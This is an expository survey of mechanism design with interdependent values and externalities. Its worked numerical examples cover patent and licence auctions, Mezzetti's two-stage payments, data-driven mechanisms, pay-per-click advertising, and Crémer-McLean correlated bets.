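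Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1 to each, and both know that state 1 would win a war with probability 0.6. Each privately knows its own cost of fighting, which doesn't affect what its opponent would get from a war, so values are private. A 60–40 split always avoids war. State 1 expects 0.6 minus its cost from fighting and state 2 expects 0.4 minus its cost, so neither would gain by refusing the split, however low its cost.

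Private information about strength is different, because when a state is stronger than its opponent believes, war is also worse for the opponent. Suppose each state's strength is uniform between 0 and 1, and state 1 wins with probability 0.5 plus half the difference between its strength and state 2's. A state with strength 1 then expects to win with probability 0.75, and if war costs each state 0.1, it expects 0.65 from fighting.

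An agreement that always avoids war can only divide the territory. Because a weak state could claim to be strong, a state's expected share cannot depend on its strength. Each state must therefore expect at least 0.65 of the territory whether it is strong or weak, and the two shares would have to add up to 1.3 times the territory. No negotiating procedure can guarantee peace here, although both states know that war is wasteful and that some division would leave both better off. As with the lemons, peace can be guaranteed only if the gains from agreement are large enough. In this example, the two states' costs of war must add up to at least half the value of the territory.

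## What changes when losers care who wins?

A firm that declines to buy a patent can end up worse off, because a competitor may buy it and take some of the firm's customers. Economists call this an allocative externality, meaning that your payoff depends on who gets the object, even if you get nothing and pay nothing. The interdependence in the earlier sections is an informational externality, because it comes from what others know.

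Bidders can care about one another's information without caring who wins, and they can care who wins without needing one another's information. The bidders for an oil tract may learn from one another's surveys but not mind which rival drills. A firm may know exactly how much it would lose if each of its rivals got a patent. Values are then private and, as Jehiel and Moldovanu note, a VCG mechanism is still efficient. But ordinary auctions can be inefficient even if all the bidders know one another's values.

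### Paying to keep a patent from a rival

Suppose firms 1 and 2 serve a market and have no use for a patent that is for sale. Firm 3 could use it to enter the market and earn 6, but firms 1 and 2 would then lose 10 each. In a second-price auction, firm 3 bids 6. Firm 1 would rather pay 6 than lose 10, so it outbids firm 3 and leaves the patent unused.

This is efficient for the three firms together, since a sale to firm 3 would give it a gain of 6 and the other two a combined loss of 20. A VCG mechanism would reach the same outcome and raise no revenue. Without firm 1, firm 2's loss of 10 would still be enough to keep the patent from firm 3, so firm 1's presence doesn't change the outcome and it pays nothing. The same is true of firm 2.

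The seller can do much better than either. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) derives the procedure that raises the most money when the seller knows everyone's payoffs. In this example, the seller asks firms 1 and 2 for 10 each and keeps the patent if both pay, but firm 3 gets it if either refuses. A firm that refuses loses 10, so each is willing to pay, and the seller collects 20. A tiny discount makes paying strictly better than refusing.

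The threat explains the difference between 6 and 20. In the auction, firm 1 could stay away without suffering a loss, because firm 2 would then buy the patent. Under the seller's procedure, firm 3 gets the patent if firm 1 stays away. In general, the seller threatens each firm that, if it stays away, the patent will go to the buyer whose ownership would hurt it most. If everyone takes part, the seller chooses the efficient outcome, and each loser pays the difference between its worst possible loss and its actual one. If the patent were worth 25 to firm 3, the seller would sell it to firm 3 for 25, and firms 1 and 2 would pay nothing because they would already be suffering their worst possible loss.

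The procedure works only if the firms believe the threat. If firm 1 refused, the seller would have to sell firm 3 the patent for about 6, even though firm 2 would pay up to 10 to stop the sale. A seller who would probably not carry out the threat could not collect 20.

Jehiel and colleagues had Ukraine in mind. After the Soviet Union broke up, 176 intercontinental missiles remained on Ukrainian soil. The United States and Russia had no use for them but feared that another country would acquire them. Ukraine agreed to give up its nuclear weapons, and in 1994 the United States gave it $350 million in economic aid, $350 million towards dismantling the weapons and a further $200 million. Russia reportedly cancelled debts of about $900 million. Ukraine fits the model only loosely, because it also had its own reason to disarm. By one estimate, a working arsenal would have cost it more than $5 billion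 a year.

### Why a buyer might stay away

Without the seller's threat, a firm can gain by staying out of the patent auction. Whichever of firms 1 and 2 pays 6 would have done better to stay out and let the other pay. In *Strategic Nonparticipation*, Jehiel and Moldovanu (1996) show that for this reason there is no equilibrium in which all three firms are sure to take part. Firms 1 and 2 may also fail to coordinate. If both take part and each chooses at random between bidding nothing and bidding just over 6, firm 3 gets the patent about 18% of the time.

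A buyer who expects to lose may also gain by staying away. Suppose an object is worth 10 to each of three buyers, and the losers suffer as follows:

| Winner | Loss to A | Loss to B | Loss to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 4 | 8 |
| B | 2 | – | 5 |
| C | 9 | 3 | – |

The most A would pay depends on who would win otherwise. It would pay up to 19 to keep the object from C, but only 12 to keep it from B. If all three bid, A and C compete because each loses more if the other wins than if B wins. C would pay up to 18, so A wins at 18 and C loses 8. If C stays away, B would pay up to 14 and A only up to 12, so B wins at 12 and C loses only 5.

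C could not get the same result by attending and promising to bid low, because A knows that if B were about to win at 12, C would rather outbid B than lose 5. C has to make its absence certain, for example by missing the registration deadline. Jehiel and Moldovanu see this logic in the 1992 battle for the mineral water company Perrier. The French food group BSN was losing to Italy's Agnelli family, so it sold its Perrier shares to Nestlé, a rival it feared less.

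Side deals among the buyers do not settle matters either. In the patent example, any agreement leaves some group able to do better:

- If the seller keeps the patent and nobody pays anything, the seller and firm 3 can both gain from a sale.
- If firm 3 buys it for 6 or less, firms 1 and 2 would pay the seller more than that to prevent the sale.
- If they pay the seller, they could pay firm 3 a smaller sum not to buy.
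- If they pay firm 3, one of them could offer the seller slightly less not to sell, and stop paying firm 3.

Jehiel and Moldovanu prove that a stable agreement exists only if one buyer's value is large enough to outweigh everything else. Here, firm 3's value would have to be at least 40, twice the losses the firm would cause.

A model of competition can generate the losses. Jehiel and Moldovanu consider three firms that sell the same product and a patent that is useful only to the least efficient one. Suppose the price is 10 minus total output, firms 1 and 2 have a unit cost of 2, and firm 3 has a unit cost of 4. If the patent would lower firm 3's cost to 3.5, it would raise firm 3's profit by 0.52 and reduce each rival's profit by 0.61, so one of the rivals buys it and leaves it unused. If it would lower the cost to 3, it would raise firm 3's profit by 1.31 and reduce each rival's by 1.19,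 so firm 3 gets it. Jehiel and Moldovanu suggest that this is why moderate improvements can become "sleeping patents", which harms consumers.

### Why licensing makes signals multidimensional

When several firms can get a licence, each has to consider every possible set of licensees. The two firms from the earlier licensing table show why one number cannot replace the fixed and marginal costs in Jehiel and Moldovanu's patent example. The first firm has a marginal cost of 2 and a fixed cost of 7. The second firm and any other licensees have a marginal cost of 4 and no fixed cost. The price is again 10 minus total output.

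| Licensees | Profit of the firm with costs 2 and 7 | Profit of the firm with costs 4 and 0 | Profit of each other licensee, facing the first firm | Profit of each other licensee, facing the second firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm alone | 9 | 9 | – | – |
| One other | 4.1 | 4 | 1.8 | 4 |
| Two others | 2 | 2.25 | 1 | 2.25 |

The two firms would pay the same for a monopoly. The first would pay slightly more for a licence if there were one competitor, and the second would pay more if there were two. The firms also affect their competitors very differently. A firm's costs are therefore informative about its own and its competitors' profits under every set of licensees that includes it. Both kinds of externality are present, and because the signals have several dimensions, efficient implementation is generally impossible.

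### What a seller can earn from informed buyers

The procedure with threats assumed that the seller knew everyone's payoffs. In a second model by Jehiel and colleagues, each buyer privately knows what the object is worth to it and how much its winning would harm the others. Their example has two buyers, whose values and harms are all independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

The harm a buyer would cause by winning does not affect that buyer's own payoff, so the seller can act only on the average harm, 0.5. The best procedure sells to the buyer with the higher value if that value is above 0.75. Without the externality, the threshold would be 0.5.

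A buyer knows that if it refuses to take part, the seller will give the object to the other buyer, and it will lose 0.5 on average. If a low-value buyer takes part, the other buyer wins only 25% of the time, so the low-value buyer's average loss is 0.125. It will therefore pay 0.375 to take part, although it has no chance of winning. The seller's revenue averages 1.11, more than the object can be worth to either buyer.

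Without externalities, a revenue-maximising seller sells too rarely. With them, the sale itself can be inefficient, because a buyer who values the object at 0.8 may get it even if that buyer's win does 0.9 of harm.

Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1999), in *Multidimensional Mechanism Design for Auctions with Externalities*, instead assume that each buyer knows the harm it would suffer. A buyer's signal then lists its payoff for each possible winner, so with ten buyers each signal has ten numbers. Values are private, and the difficulty is maximizing revenue. The path condition from the proof of the 2001 theorem applies here too, which makes the optimal mechanism hard to find.

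Jehiel and colleagues therefore consider buyers who are alike before they learn their signals, and auctions in which each buyer submits a single number. If the seller must sell and the distribution of signals meets a standard condition, the auction of this kind that raises the most revenue is a second-price auction, with an entry fee if losers always benefit from a sale. Each buyer bids its own value plus the average loss it would suffer if another buyer won. With two buyers, no mechanism that always sells raises more.

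A buyer's payoff from refusing to take part depends on its signal. But if a rival's win always harms the other buyers, the seller can get everyone to take part by persuading only the buyer who values the object least and would suffer least from losing it.

In the two-buyer example with uniform numbers, a second-price auction now raises 0.77 on average instead of 1.11. The seller can no longer charge every buyer for protection from a rival's win, because some buyers know that such a win would hardly hurt them. A reserve price, below which the seller keeps the object, may not help the seller. It raises the price in some cases, but it also makes a rival less likely to win, which leads some buyers to bid less. If keeping the object is worth little to the seller, the best reserve price is zero. As that value rises, the best reserve price jumps to more than 0.2.

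### Mobile phone licences in Germany

In 2000, Germany auctioned licences for third-generation mobile phone networks. Every firm's profit depended on how many others won one. *The German UMTS Design* (Ewerhart and Moldovanu, 2002) reports an investment bank's estimate that a licence would be worth €14.75 billion in a market with six firms, €15.88 billion with five and €17.6 billion with four.

The government sold 12 blocks of spectrum. A firm needed at least two for a licence and could buy up to three, so the four incumbents could have kept every newcomer out by taking three each. The seventh bidder dropped out in round 125, when a block cost €2.5 billion. That left six firms for six possible licences, and the auction could have ended there. But the firms, especially the two largest incumbents, went on bidding for a third block until round 173, when a block cost €4.2 billion. Nobody else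 dropped out, so each firm got two blocks, as it would have in round 125, and together they paid almost €20 billion more.

By the bank's estimates, each incumbent would have gained €2.85 billion if both newcomers had left. That gain alone would have justified paying €2.5 billion for a third block that drove them out, but not €4.2 billion. The incumbents also wanted the extra capacity, so the €20 billion does not measure what they would have paid to exclude competitors. Critics of the design, including Moldovanu, had predicted that the incumbents would probably take all the licences, but they did not.

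Selling more licences does not necessarily bring in more competitors. Hoppe, Jehiel and Moldovanu (2004), in *License Auctions and Market Structure*, trace this to incumbents relying on one another to keep newcomers out. In the example with firms 1, 2 and 3, suppose the seller offers two licences instead of one patent. Each incumbent can buy a licence for 6, and neither can rely on the other to keep firm 3 out, because an incumbent that gave up its licence would let firm 3 in and lose 10. Firm 3 had some chance of entering when there was one patent, but now it has none.

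The prospect of losing to incumbents can also keep newcomers from bidding. Revenue from the European auctions ranged from €20 per inhabitant in Switzerland to €650 in Britain, although the licences were worth similar amounts. Klemperer (2001) attributes this partly to designs that made collusion easy and failed to attract entrants, and partly to the order in which the countries held their auctions.

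Consumers also care who wins, but they do not bid. Ewerhart and Moldovanu point out that competition reduces the industry's total profit, so a single firm may be willing to pay more for a monopoly than several firms together would pay to compete. An auction that gives the licences to those who value them most could then produce a monopoly. The regulator has to protect consumers before the bidding starts, mainly by choosing the number of licences. Several European countries offered one more licence than they had incumbents, which guaranteed at least one newcomer if every licence was sold to a different firm.

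## Can payments made after the outcome is known restore efficiency?

They can if every agent finds out what the outcome is worth to it and reports that amount honestly before the final payments. In the mechanisms that the 2001 theorem covers, payments depend only on what agents report before the decision. Mezzetti (2004), in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, adds a second round of reports:

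1. Agents report their signals, and the designer chooses the outcome with the highest total value according to those reports.
2. Each agent sees what the outcome is worth to it and reports that amount.
3. Each agent receives the sum of the amounts that the others reported.

In Maskin's example, each bidder values the object at its own private part plus both common parts. If bidder 1's signal (p₁, c₁) is (4, 2) and bidder 2's is (3, 1), the object is worth 7 to bidder 1 and 6 to bidder 2. Bidder 1 gets the object and reports a payoff of 7. Bidder 2 doesn't get it, reports 0 and is paid 7. Each bidder's total payoff is then 7, the value created by the allocation.

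Without a second round, no auction could tell the signals (4, 2) and (2, 4) apart. With it, bidder 1 does best to report either one honestly:

| Bidder 1's true signal | Signal it reports | Winner | Object's value to bidder 1 | Payment to bidder 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) | (4, 2) | Bidder 1 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| (4, 2) | (2, 4) | Bidder 2 | – | 6 | 6 |
| (2, 4) | (2, 4) | Bidder 2 | – | 8 | 8 |
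| (2, 4) | (4, 2) | Bidder 1 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Winning is worth 7 to bidder 1 either way, but losing is worth 6 or 8, because bidder 2's realised value depends on bidder 1's true common part. Bidder 2 has no reason to lie either. If it exaggerated its private part and won, it would get an object worth 6 instead of a payment of 7.

The argument does not need single crossing or one-dimensional signals. If the others report honestly, an agent's own payoff plus the payoffs they report equals the total realised value, so the agent wants the efficient outcome. In terms of the 2001 proof, the agent's private trade-off between the parts of its signal then matches society's. *Auction Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Mezzetti 2003), a longer working paper, shows that honesty is an equilibrium whatever the distribution of signals, and that this holds even when payoffs are partly random. If the object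 turned out to be worth 5 or 9 with equal probability, bidder 2 would still expect to receive 7.

### Covering the payments

In the example, the seller pays out 7 and collects nothing. It can recover the money by charging each agent an amount that does not depend on that agent's own reports. Suppose that no part of a signal can be negative, and that the seller charges each bidder what the object would be worth to the other bidder if the charged bidder's common part were zero. Bidder 1 then pays 3 + 1 = 4 and bidder 2 pays 4 + 2 = 6. Bidder 1 ends up with 3, bidder 2 with 1 and the seller with 3. In general, the seller's net revenue equals the lower private part.

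Achieving efficiency this way is expensive for the seller. If all four numbers are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the seller earns 0.33 on average, compared with 1.15 in the second-best auction, which is only slightly less efficient.

Mezzetti proves that agents without a seller can balance the budget exactly. But the budget then balances only if everyone reports honestly, and honest reporting is best for an agent only on average over the others' signals.

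Whether agents would join voluntarily is a separate question. If two bidders with uniform signals share out an object that nobody owns, each would pay up to 1 on average to take part. Their fees can total 2, which is more than the 1.67 that the payments cost, so both join.

### Paying for the right amount of information

The second round also gives agents the right incentive to gather information. Mezzetti credits Bergemann and Välimäki (2002) with showing that ordinary mechanisms do not provide this incentive when values are interdependent, even when they allocate efficiently.

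Suppose a site contains ore with probability ½. The site is worth 3 to firm 1 with ore and 0 without, and it is worth 2 to firm 2 with ore and 1 without. Only firm 1 can test the ground. Without a test, the site is worth 1.5 on average to either firm. With a perfect test, firm 1 gets the site if there is ore and firm 2 gets it if there isn't, for an average value of 2. The test is therefore worth 0.5 to the two firms together.

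Without a second round, an efficient mechanism has to make losing worth 1.5 to firm 1, so that firm 1 is indifferent between winning and losing when there is a 50% chance of ore. After a perfect test, firm 1 would get either 3 or 1.5, an average of 2.25, compared with 1.5 without the test. It would therefore spend up to 0.75 on a test that adds only 0.5 to total expected value. If ore made the site worth less to firm 2 (0 with ore and 1 without), firm 1 would spend at most 0.375 on the test, which would still add 0.5.

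In the two-round mechanism, firm 1 receives firm 2's realised value whenever it loses, so it gains exactly 0.5 from the test. This stops working if the charges must also balance the budget. With two agents, each then keeps only half of any increase in total value and so gathers too little information.

### No reason to tell the truth

The weak point is the second report, because bidder 1 receives the same amount whether it reports a value of 0, 7 or 700, while bidder 2's payment depends entirely on that report. Bidder 2 could offer a small bribe for a higher figure, and a bidder who disliked its rival could report 0 without losing any money. If bidder 2 expected a report of 0, it would exaggerate its private part in the first round to win the object.

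Nath and Zoeter (2013), in *A strict ex-post incentive compatible mechanism for interdependent valuations*, call this a major weakness and propose a version in which honest second reports are strictly best. It adds a penalty equal to the square of the gap between an agent's reported payoff and the payoff implied by the reported signals. *Dynamic Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Nath, Zoeter and colleagues, 2015) describes this penalty in detail. In the example, the reported signals imply a payoff of 7, so bidder 1 loses 1 if it reports 6 and nothing if it reports 7.

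The designer must then keep the signal reports secret. Suppose everyone can see them and bidder 2 claims a common part of 5 instead of 1. Bidder 1 still wins an object worth 7, but the reports imply a value of 11. Bidder 1 will report a value of 11 to avoid a penalty of 16, and bidder 2 will collect 11 instead of 7. Mezzetti's version, which has no penalty, does not need secrecy.

Even with secrecy, the penalty can hurt honest agents. If bidder 2 told the same lie and bidder 1 honestly reported 7, bidder 1 would lose 16. An honest agent would also pay a penalty whenever luck made the object worth more or less than the signals implied.

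Nath and colleagues extend the penalty to repeated decisions, such as hospitals outsourcing work to specialists whose efficiency changes over time. Agents make both rounds of reports in every period, and no honest agent expects to lose by taking part. The result requires that an agent's value depend only on the signals of those chosen for the task, and that agents who are not chosen get nothing.

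### Fining liars

Second reports can also expose lies in the first round. Mezzetti calls one such scheme "shoot the liar". Suppose the earlier bidders have values v₁ = s₁ + 0.5·s₂ and v₂ = s₂ + 0.5·s₁, with signals that are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The bidder who reports the higher signal wins and pays the full value that the reports imply. The winner then reports the object's actual value, and the loser pays a fine if it differs from the implied value.

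If the signals are 0.6 and 0.9, bidder 2 wins and pays 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2. If bidder 1 claimed 0.5 instead, the reports would imply a value of 1.15, and bidder 2's report of 1.2 would expose the lie. A bidder can gain only by understating its signal, but then it risks losing and paying the fine. Both bidders therefore report honestly, and the seller gets the whole value of the object, 0.83 on average, compared with 0.5 in the generalized Vickrey auction.

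Mezzetti proves that a seller can capture the whole value if and only if every profitable lie has some chance of contradicting another agent's payoff. Maskin's example fails this condition because the private part of bidder 1's information never affects bidder 2, so no other agent's payoff can contradict what bidder 1 says about it.

Fines can also make trade efficient. Kunimoto and Zhang (2022), in *Efficient bilateral trade via two-stage mechanisms*, find that if only one party has private information, both Mezzetti's payments and the fines lead to efficient voluntary trade. If both parties have private information, the payments never do so in their example, but the fines sometimes do.

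For the earlier buyer and seller, who value an asset at b + 0.5s and s + 0.5b, paying each party the other's reported payoff would require an average subsidy of 0.33, more than the 0.25 for generalized Vickrey payments. With fines instead, they could trade whenever b exceeds s, at a price halfway between the two values that their reports imply. Whoever then holds the asset reports its value, and the other party pays an outsider a fine of 1 if that value contradicts the signal that party reported. Any lie that might improve the price risks the fine, so the parties achieve all the gains from trade without a subsidy, rather than the half they could achieve with no second round.

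### Late, unclear or uncollectable payoffs

All these schemes require agents to know their payoffs before the final payments. Mezzetti does not think waiting is a problem in most applications, but an oil field can produce for decades, and the losing bidders would have to remain part of the deal until the winner knew what the field was worth.

Jehiel and Moldovanu objected in their 2005 survey that agents may never have more than a noisy, subjective sense of how an outcome affected them. Noise with a mean of zero does not change Mezzetti's payments on average, but a rule that fines every mismatch would punish honest agents for it.

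Agents may also be unable to pay. In the shoot-the-liar example, Mezzetti sets the fine above 2, although the object is never worth more than 1.5. A bidder who would go bankrupt before paying the full fine has less to fear from lying.

### Royalties and shares

Payments can instead depend on results that everyone can check, such as sales or profits, so nobody has to report a payoff. In the earlier lemons example, an asset of quality q is worth q to the seller and 1.5q to the buyer, and no fixed price leads to trade. If the asset's earnings are public, the buyer can promise the seller 80% of them. The seller then gets 1.2q and the buyer keeps 0.3q, so both gain at every quality and the asset always changes hands.

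Mezzetti credits Hansen (1985) and Crémer (1987) with showing that payments of this kind can also raise a seller's revenue. Suppose two firms would earn 100 and 80 from a licence after investing 20 each. The licence is worth 80 and 60 to them, so the price in a second-price auction with cash bids is 60. If they bid shares of their earnings instead, they can offer up to 80% and 75%. The first firm wins and pays 75% of its earnings, which is 75.

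Bidding in shares can also give the licence to the wrong firm. A third firm that would earn 50 without investing anything could offer almost 100% of its earnings, and would win although the licence is worth 80 to the strongest firm. A winner that keeps only a quarter of its earnings has less reason to increase them. Contingent payments are nevertheless common. Mezzetti quotes William Samuelson's examples from 1987, including takeovers paid for in shares, oil leases with revenue sharing and incentive contracts in defence procurement.

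### Measuring what everyone wanted to know

In *Data-Driven Mechanism Design*, Dirk Bergemann and five colleagues base payments on an estimate of the state, an uncertain fact that matters to everyone. Each agent knows its own preferences and has a signal about the state. After the decision, the designer obtains the estimate, perhaps from sales data. Each agent then receives the payoffs that the others would have if the estimate were right and their reported preferences were true, minus a charge that its own reports cannot affect.

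In Maskin's example, the state is the sum of the common parts, 2 + 1 = 3. If the seller can measure this sum afterwards, the winner can pay it plus the rival's private part, for a total of 6 for an object worth 7. Bidders need to report only their private parts, and the object always goes to the bidder who values it most. With uniform signals, the seller earns 1.33 on average, more than in the second-best auction.

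Bergemann and colleagues also prove that reports alone are not enough in a decision where nothing is for sale. Suppose two partners choose the size x of a factory. Partner i loses (x − θᵢ − ω)², where ω is demand and θᵢ is how much bigger than demand partner i wants the factory to be. The efficient size is expected demand plus the average of θ₁ and θ₂.

Let demand be the sum of the partners' signals, s₁ + s₂, and let both θ₂ and s₂ be 0. Partner 1's ideal size is 6 whether its (θ₁, s₁) is (4, 2) or (2, 4), but the efficient size is 4 in the first case and 5 in the second. A mechanism that relies on reports alone therefore has the same problem as in Maskin's auction.

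Now suppose the designer measures demand and makes partner 1 bear partner 2's loss as well as its own. If (θ₁, s₁) is (4, 2), an honest report leads to a factory of size 4 and a loss of 4 for each partner. Reporting (2, 4) instead leads to size 5, which cuts partner 1's own loss to 1 but raises partner 2's to 9.

The designer can then credit partner 1 with the loss that partner 2 would have suffered by deciding alone. Partner 1's net payment is a quarter of the squared difference between θ₁ and θ₂, minus the square of the amount by which its signal moved the demand forecast. Partner 1 pays for moving the decision toward its own preference and earns money for improving the forecast. If partner 2 would have forecast demand of 3 without partner 1's signal, partner 1 pays 4 − 1 = 3.

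An estimate that is right on average gives exactly the right incentives if payoffs are linear in the state. Otherwise, noise in the estimate can distort incentives. Suppose partner 2 earns 1 for each unit it sells and pays 0.25 for each unit of capacity. If demand is 10, partner 2 gets 7.5 from a factory of size 10 and 7 from one of size 12. But if the estimate of demand is equally likely to be 8 or 12, the computed payoff averages 6.5 for the smaller factory and 7 for the larger, so partner 1 would earn more by pushing for the larger one. Bergemann and colleagues prove that under standard smoothness conditions, the most an agent can gain by lying shrinks to zero as the data improve, at about the same rate as the error in the estimate.

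The measurement must not come from the first-round reports, even if those reports together would reveal the state, because agents could then manipulate their payments. Agents could instead gather data after the decision and report it, with each agent's payment depending only on the others' data. Each agent is then indifferent about what data to report, as in Mezzetti's second round.

The method also fails if one agent's preferences directly affect another's payoff. An agent's report would then change the payoffs that determine its own payment, the same effect that let bidders gain by shading their reports in the interdependent version of the VCG mechanism.

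### Paying per click

Online advertising already uses payments of this kind. Suppose advertisers bid for one slot, and each has private data about how often users click. An advertiser that earns $4 per click and expects a 5% click rate values a display of its ad at $0.20, the same as one that earns $2 per click and expects a 10% click rate, so bids per display cannot distinguish them.

If every ad has the same click rate, the slot should go to the advertiser that earns the most per click, and a second-price auction with payment per click achieves this. The winner's total payment is proportional to the actual click rate, so no advertiser gains by misreporting that rate.

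The solution fails if ads have different click rates. Suppose A earns $3 per click and 5% of viewers click on its ad, while B earns $2 per click and 10% click. A display is worth $0.15 to A and $0.20 to B, so B should win. But if the winner pays the rival's value per click, A can win by claiming that everyone clicks on its ad. It then pays $2 per click and makes an average profit of $0.05 per display.

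A should pay $0.20 per display, but the platform cannot work out that price from A's clicks alone, because it also depends on how often users would have clicked on B's ad. The platform needs to estimate that rate from other auctions or outside sources. Bergemann and colleagues suggest a lottery as another way to get the information. The platform could show the efficient ad 98% of the time and otherwise choose between the two at random. If B is the efficient winner, A's ad appears 1% of the time, and charging B $300 for each click on A's ad makes B pay $0.15 on average. The less often the platform shows the wrong ad, the larger this charge has to be.

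Bergemann and colleagues also apply their mechanism to text that a language model writes under the influence of several advertisers. Each advertiser has preferences about the text and holds data about what the user wants. The platform compares the text with what its own reference model would have written, and uses clicks, follow-up questions and reading time to estimate what the user wanted. An advertiser pays for pulling the text away from the reference model or from what the other advertisers want, and it may be paid if its data improve the answer.

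## Does efficiency return when agents' information overlaps?

In theory, efficiency usually returns, because one agent's report can be checked against another's. How large the payments must be depends on how much the agents' information overlaps. The 2001 theorem rules out such checks by assuming that signals are independent. That assumption often fails. For example, two bidders who have surveyed the same oil field tend to have similar findings.

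### Using one report to check another

Suppose each of two agents has a signal that is high or low with equal probability, and the signals match 80% of the time. The designer pays each agent 2 if the two reports match and charges it 8 if they differ. If the other agent reports honestly, an agent who does the same expects a payment of 0.8·2 − 0.2·8 = 0. If it instead reports the opposite of its signal, the reports match only 20% of the time and it expects 0.2·2 − 0.8·8 = −6.

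In Maskin's example, where a bidder's value is its own private part plus both common parts, the bet restores efficiency. Let each common part be 2 or 4 with equal probability, let the two common parts match 80% of the time, and let the private parts be independent of everything else. The seller can proceed in two steps:

1. Each bidder reports its common part and takes the bet.
2. The seller announces the sum of the two common parts and holds a second-price auction.

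Once the bidders know the sum, their values are private, so each bids its value and the one with the higher private part wins. A bidder who reports 2 instead of 4 lowers its rival's bid by 2 and so gains at most 2, but it loses 6 on the bet. Bidders with signals (4, 2) and (2, 4) behaved the same way under independence, but the bet separates them.

The economists who developed this idea mainly wanted to know how much a seller could earn. Following their 1985 paper, Crémer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, identify when a seller can earn as much as if it knew every bidder's willingness to pay. Suppose two bidders value an object at 2 or 4, and their values match 80% of the time. The seller can use the bet to learn the values and then charge the winner its full value. A bidder who claims 2 instead of 4 saves at most 2 on the price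 but again loses 6 on the bet.

Full extraction requires that agents with different signals have different beliefs, and that the beliefs after one signal are never a mixture of the beliefs after other signals. If a medium signal leads to beliefs exactly halfway between those of a low and a high signal, then any bet worth zero to an agent with the medium signal is worth zero on average across agents with the other two, so the seller cannot make it unattractive to both.

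*Correlated Information and Mechanism Design* (McAfee and Reny, 1992) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for reducing agents' profits from private information to almost nothing in a large class of problems. McAfee and Reny wrote that such results "cast doubt on the value of the current mechanism design paradigm" (quoted in Neeman, 2004, *The relevance of private information in mechanism design*). Much of mechanism design theory depends on private information being valuable to its owner.

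### How large the bets must be

The bet must be larger when the signals overlap less. If signals match with probability m, a reward of (1 − m)·K when reports match and a charge of m·K when they differ leave an honest agent with zero on average and cost a liar (2m − 1)·K on average. To keep the cost of lying at 6, K must grow without limit as m approaches 50%. The last column below shows the outcome when an agent can pay no more than 8.

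| Signals match | Reward for a match | Charge for a mismatch | Cost of lying if no charge can exceed 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 60% | 12 | 18 | 2.7 |
| 51% | 147 | 153 | 0.3 |
| 50% | no bet works | no bet works | 0 |

Jehiel and Moldovanu remark that the known mechanisms of this kind are not very intuitive and may need unlimited transfers. Neeman credits Jacques Robert with showing that if bidders are risk averse or have limited liability, the seller's profit changes continuously with the degree of correlation. Nearly independent signals then give the seller nearly the same profit as independent ones.

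The designer also has to know the agents' beliefs accurately. Suppose it sets the stakes at 147 and 153 because it thinks signals match 51% of the time, but the true rate is 49%. An honest agent then loses 6 on average and a liar breaks even, so the bet rewards lying. The ex post standard was meant to remove this dependence on beliefs, and large stakes make the problem worse.

Large stakes also give agents more reason to cheat. An agent who finds out what the other will report can match it every time, which is worth 2 per bet when signals match 80% of the time and 147 when they match 51% of the time. It is also an equilibrium for both agents to report "high" whatever their signals, and both prefer this to honesty because they always match and collect the reward. Neeman reports that Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort found the same continuity as Robert when agents can collude, even if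 they are risk neutral and can pay any amount.

Such side bets are rare in real auctions, perhaps for these reasons. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) shows that full extraction fails if payments depend only on bids, as they do in the most popular auction formats.

### When two agents share beliefs but not values

Neeman's own objection applies even if agents are risk neutral, can pay any amount and never collude. Suppose two neighbours can build a footbridge for 0.9, and each values it at 0 or 1 with equal probability, so it is worth building if at least one values it. If the values are independent, no voluntary scheme that covers its costs always gets the bridge built when it is worth building, because a neighbour who values it can claim not to and hope the other will pay. If each neighbour instead thinks the other is of the same type with probability ⅔, a bet can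 reveal who values the bridge, which makes such a scheme possible.

A third type of neighbour might not value the bridge but have the same beliefs as one who does. A bet's outcome depends on what the other neighbour reports, so both types expect the same from any bet, and bets can't be used to distinguish them. If both neighbours have these beliefs, each one's value is independent of the other's, and free-riding returns. The inefficiency is small if the third type is rare. But Neeman proves that when the cost grows in proportion to the number of members, the chance of any voluntary, self-financing scheme providing the good falls to zero as the group grows.

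Crémer and McLean's results therefore assume that an agent's beliefs reveal its preferences. Whether this is typical depends on how one models information. It holds for almost all probability distributions if each agent has a fixed, finite number of possible signals. But Heifetz and Neeman (2004), in *On the Generic (Im)possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, consider all possible beliefs, including beliefs about other agents' beliefs, and find that the distributions that allow full extraction are negligible. Neeman also cites a construction by Bergemann and Morris, which starts with any model in which beliefs reveal preferences and gives each agent a tiny chance of having a different value with the same beliefs. The new model can be arbitrarily close to the original, but it no longer allows full extraction.

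This objection is much more damaging to extraction than to efficiency. In the auction with the two-step procedure, a bidder's beliefs reveal nothing about its private part, so the seller cannot take the winner's profit. The object still goes to the right bidder, because the second-price auction handles the private parts and the bet only has to reveal the common ones. McLean and Postlewaite (2015) make the same distinction in *Implementation with interdependent valuations*. An efficient mechanism needs the bet only to elicit information that affects other agents' values.

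### Agents who barely move the estimate

Richard McLean and Andrew Postlewaite looked for cases in which small payments are enough to make agents report truthfully. Suppose every agent's value depends on its own tastes and on an unknown state, such as the amount of oil in the ground. Other agents' signals matter to the agent only as evidence about the state. An agent whose report hardly affects the group's estimate of the state can gain little by lying about its evidence.

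*Informational Size and Incentive Compatibility* (2002), which concerns the exchange of goods, introduced the idea of informational size, and *Informational Size and Efficient Auctions* (2004) applied it to auctions. In the 2015 paper, an agent's informational size is the smallest number ε such that, for every signal the agent might have and every false report it might make, the chance that the false report would shift the estimate by more than ε is at most ε. The shift is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of the possible states.

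Suppose a group must decide whether to drill. Oil is present with probability ½, each member has a survey that is right 80% of the time, and the surveys' errors are independent. Each member's informational size is 0.37 in a group of three and 0.12 in a group of eleven.

If the group drills when most reports point to oil, a false report changes the decision only when the other members are evenly split. Suppose changing the decision is worth at most 10 to any member. The designer can pay each member a bonus if its report matches the next member's. Two honest reports match 68% of the time, while a false report matches an honest one 32% of the time, so lying reduces a member's expected payment by 36% of the bonus.

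| Members | Chance that the others are evenly split | Bonus that makes honesty optimal | Most that all the bonuses can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32% | 8.9 | 27 |
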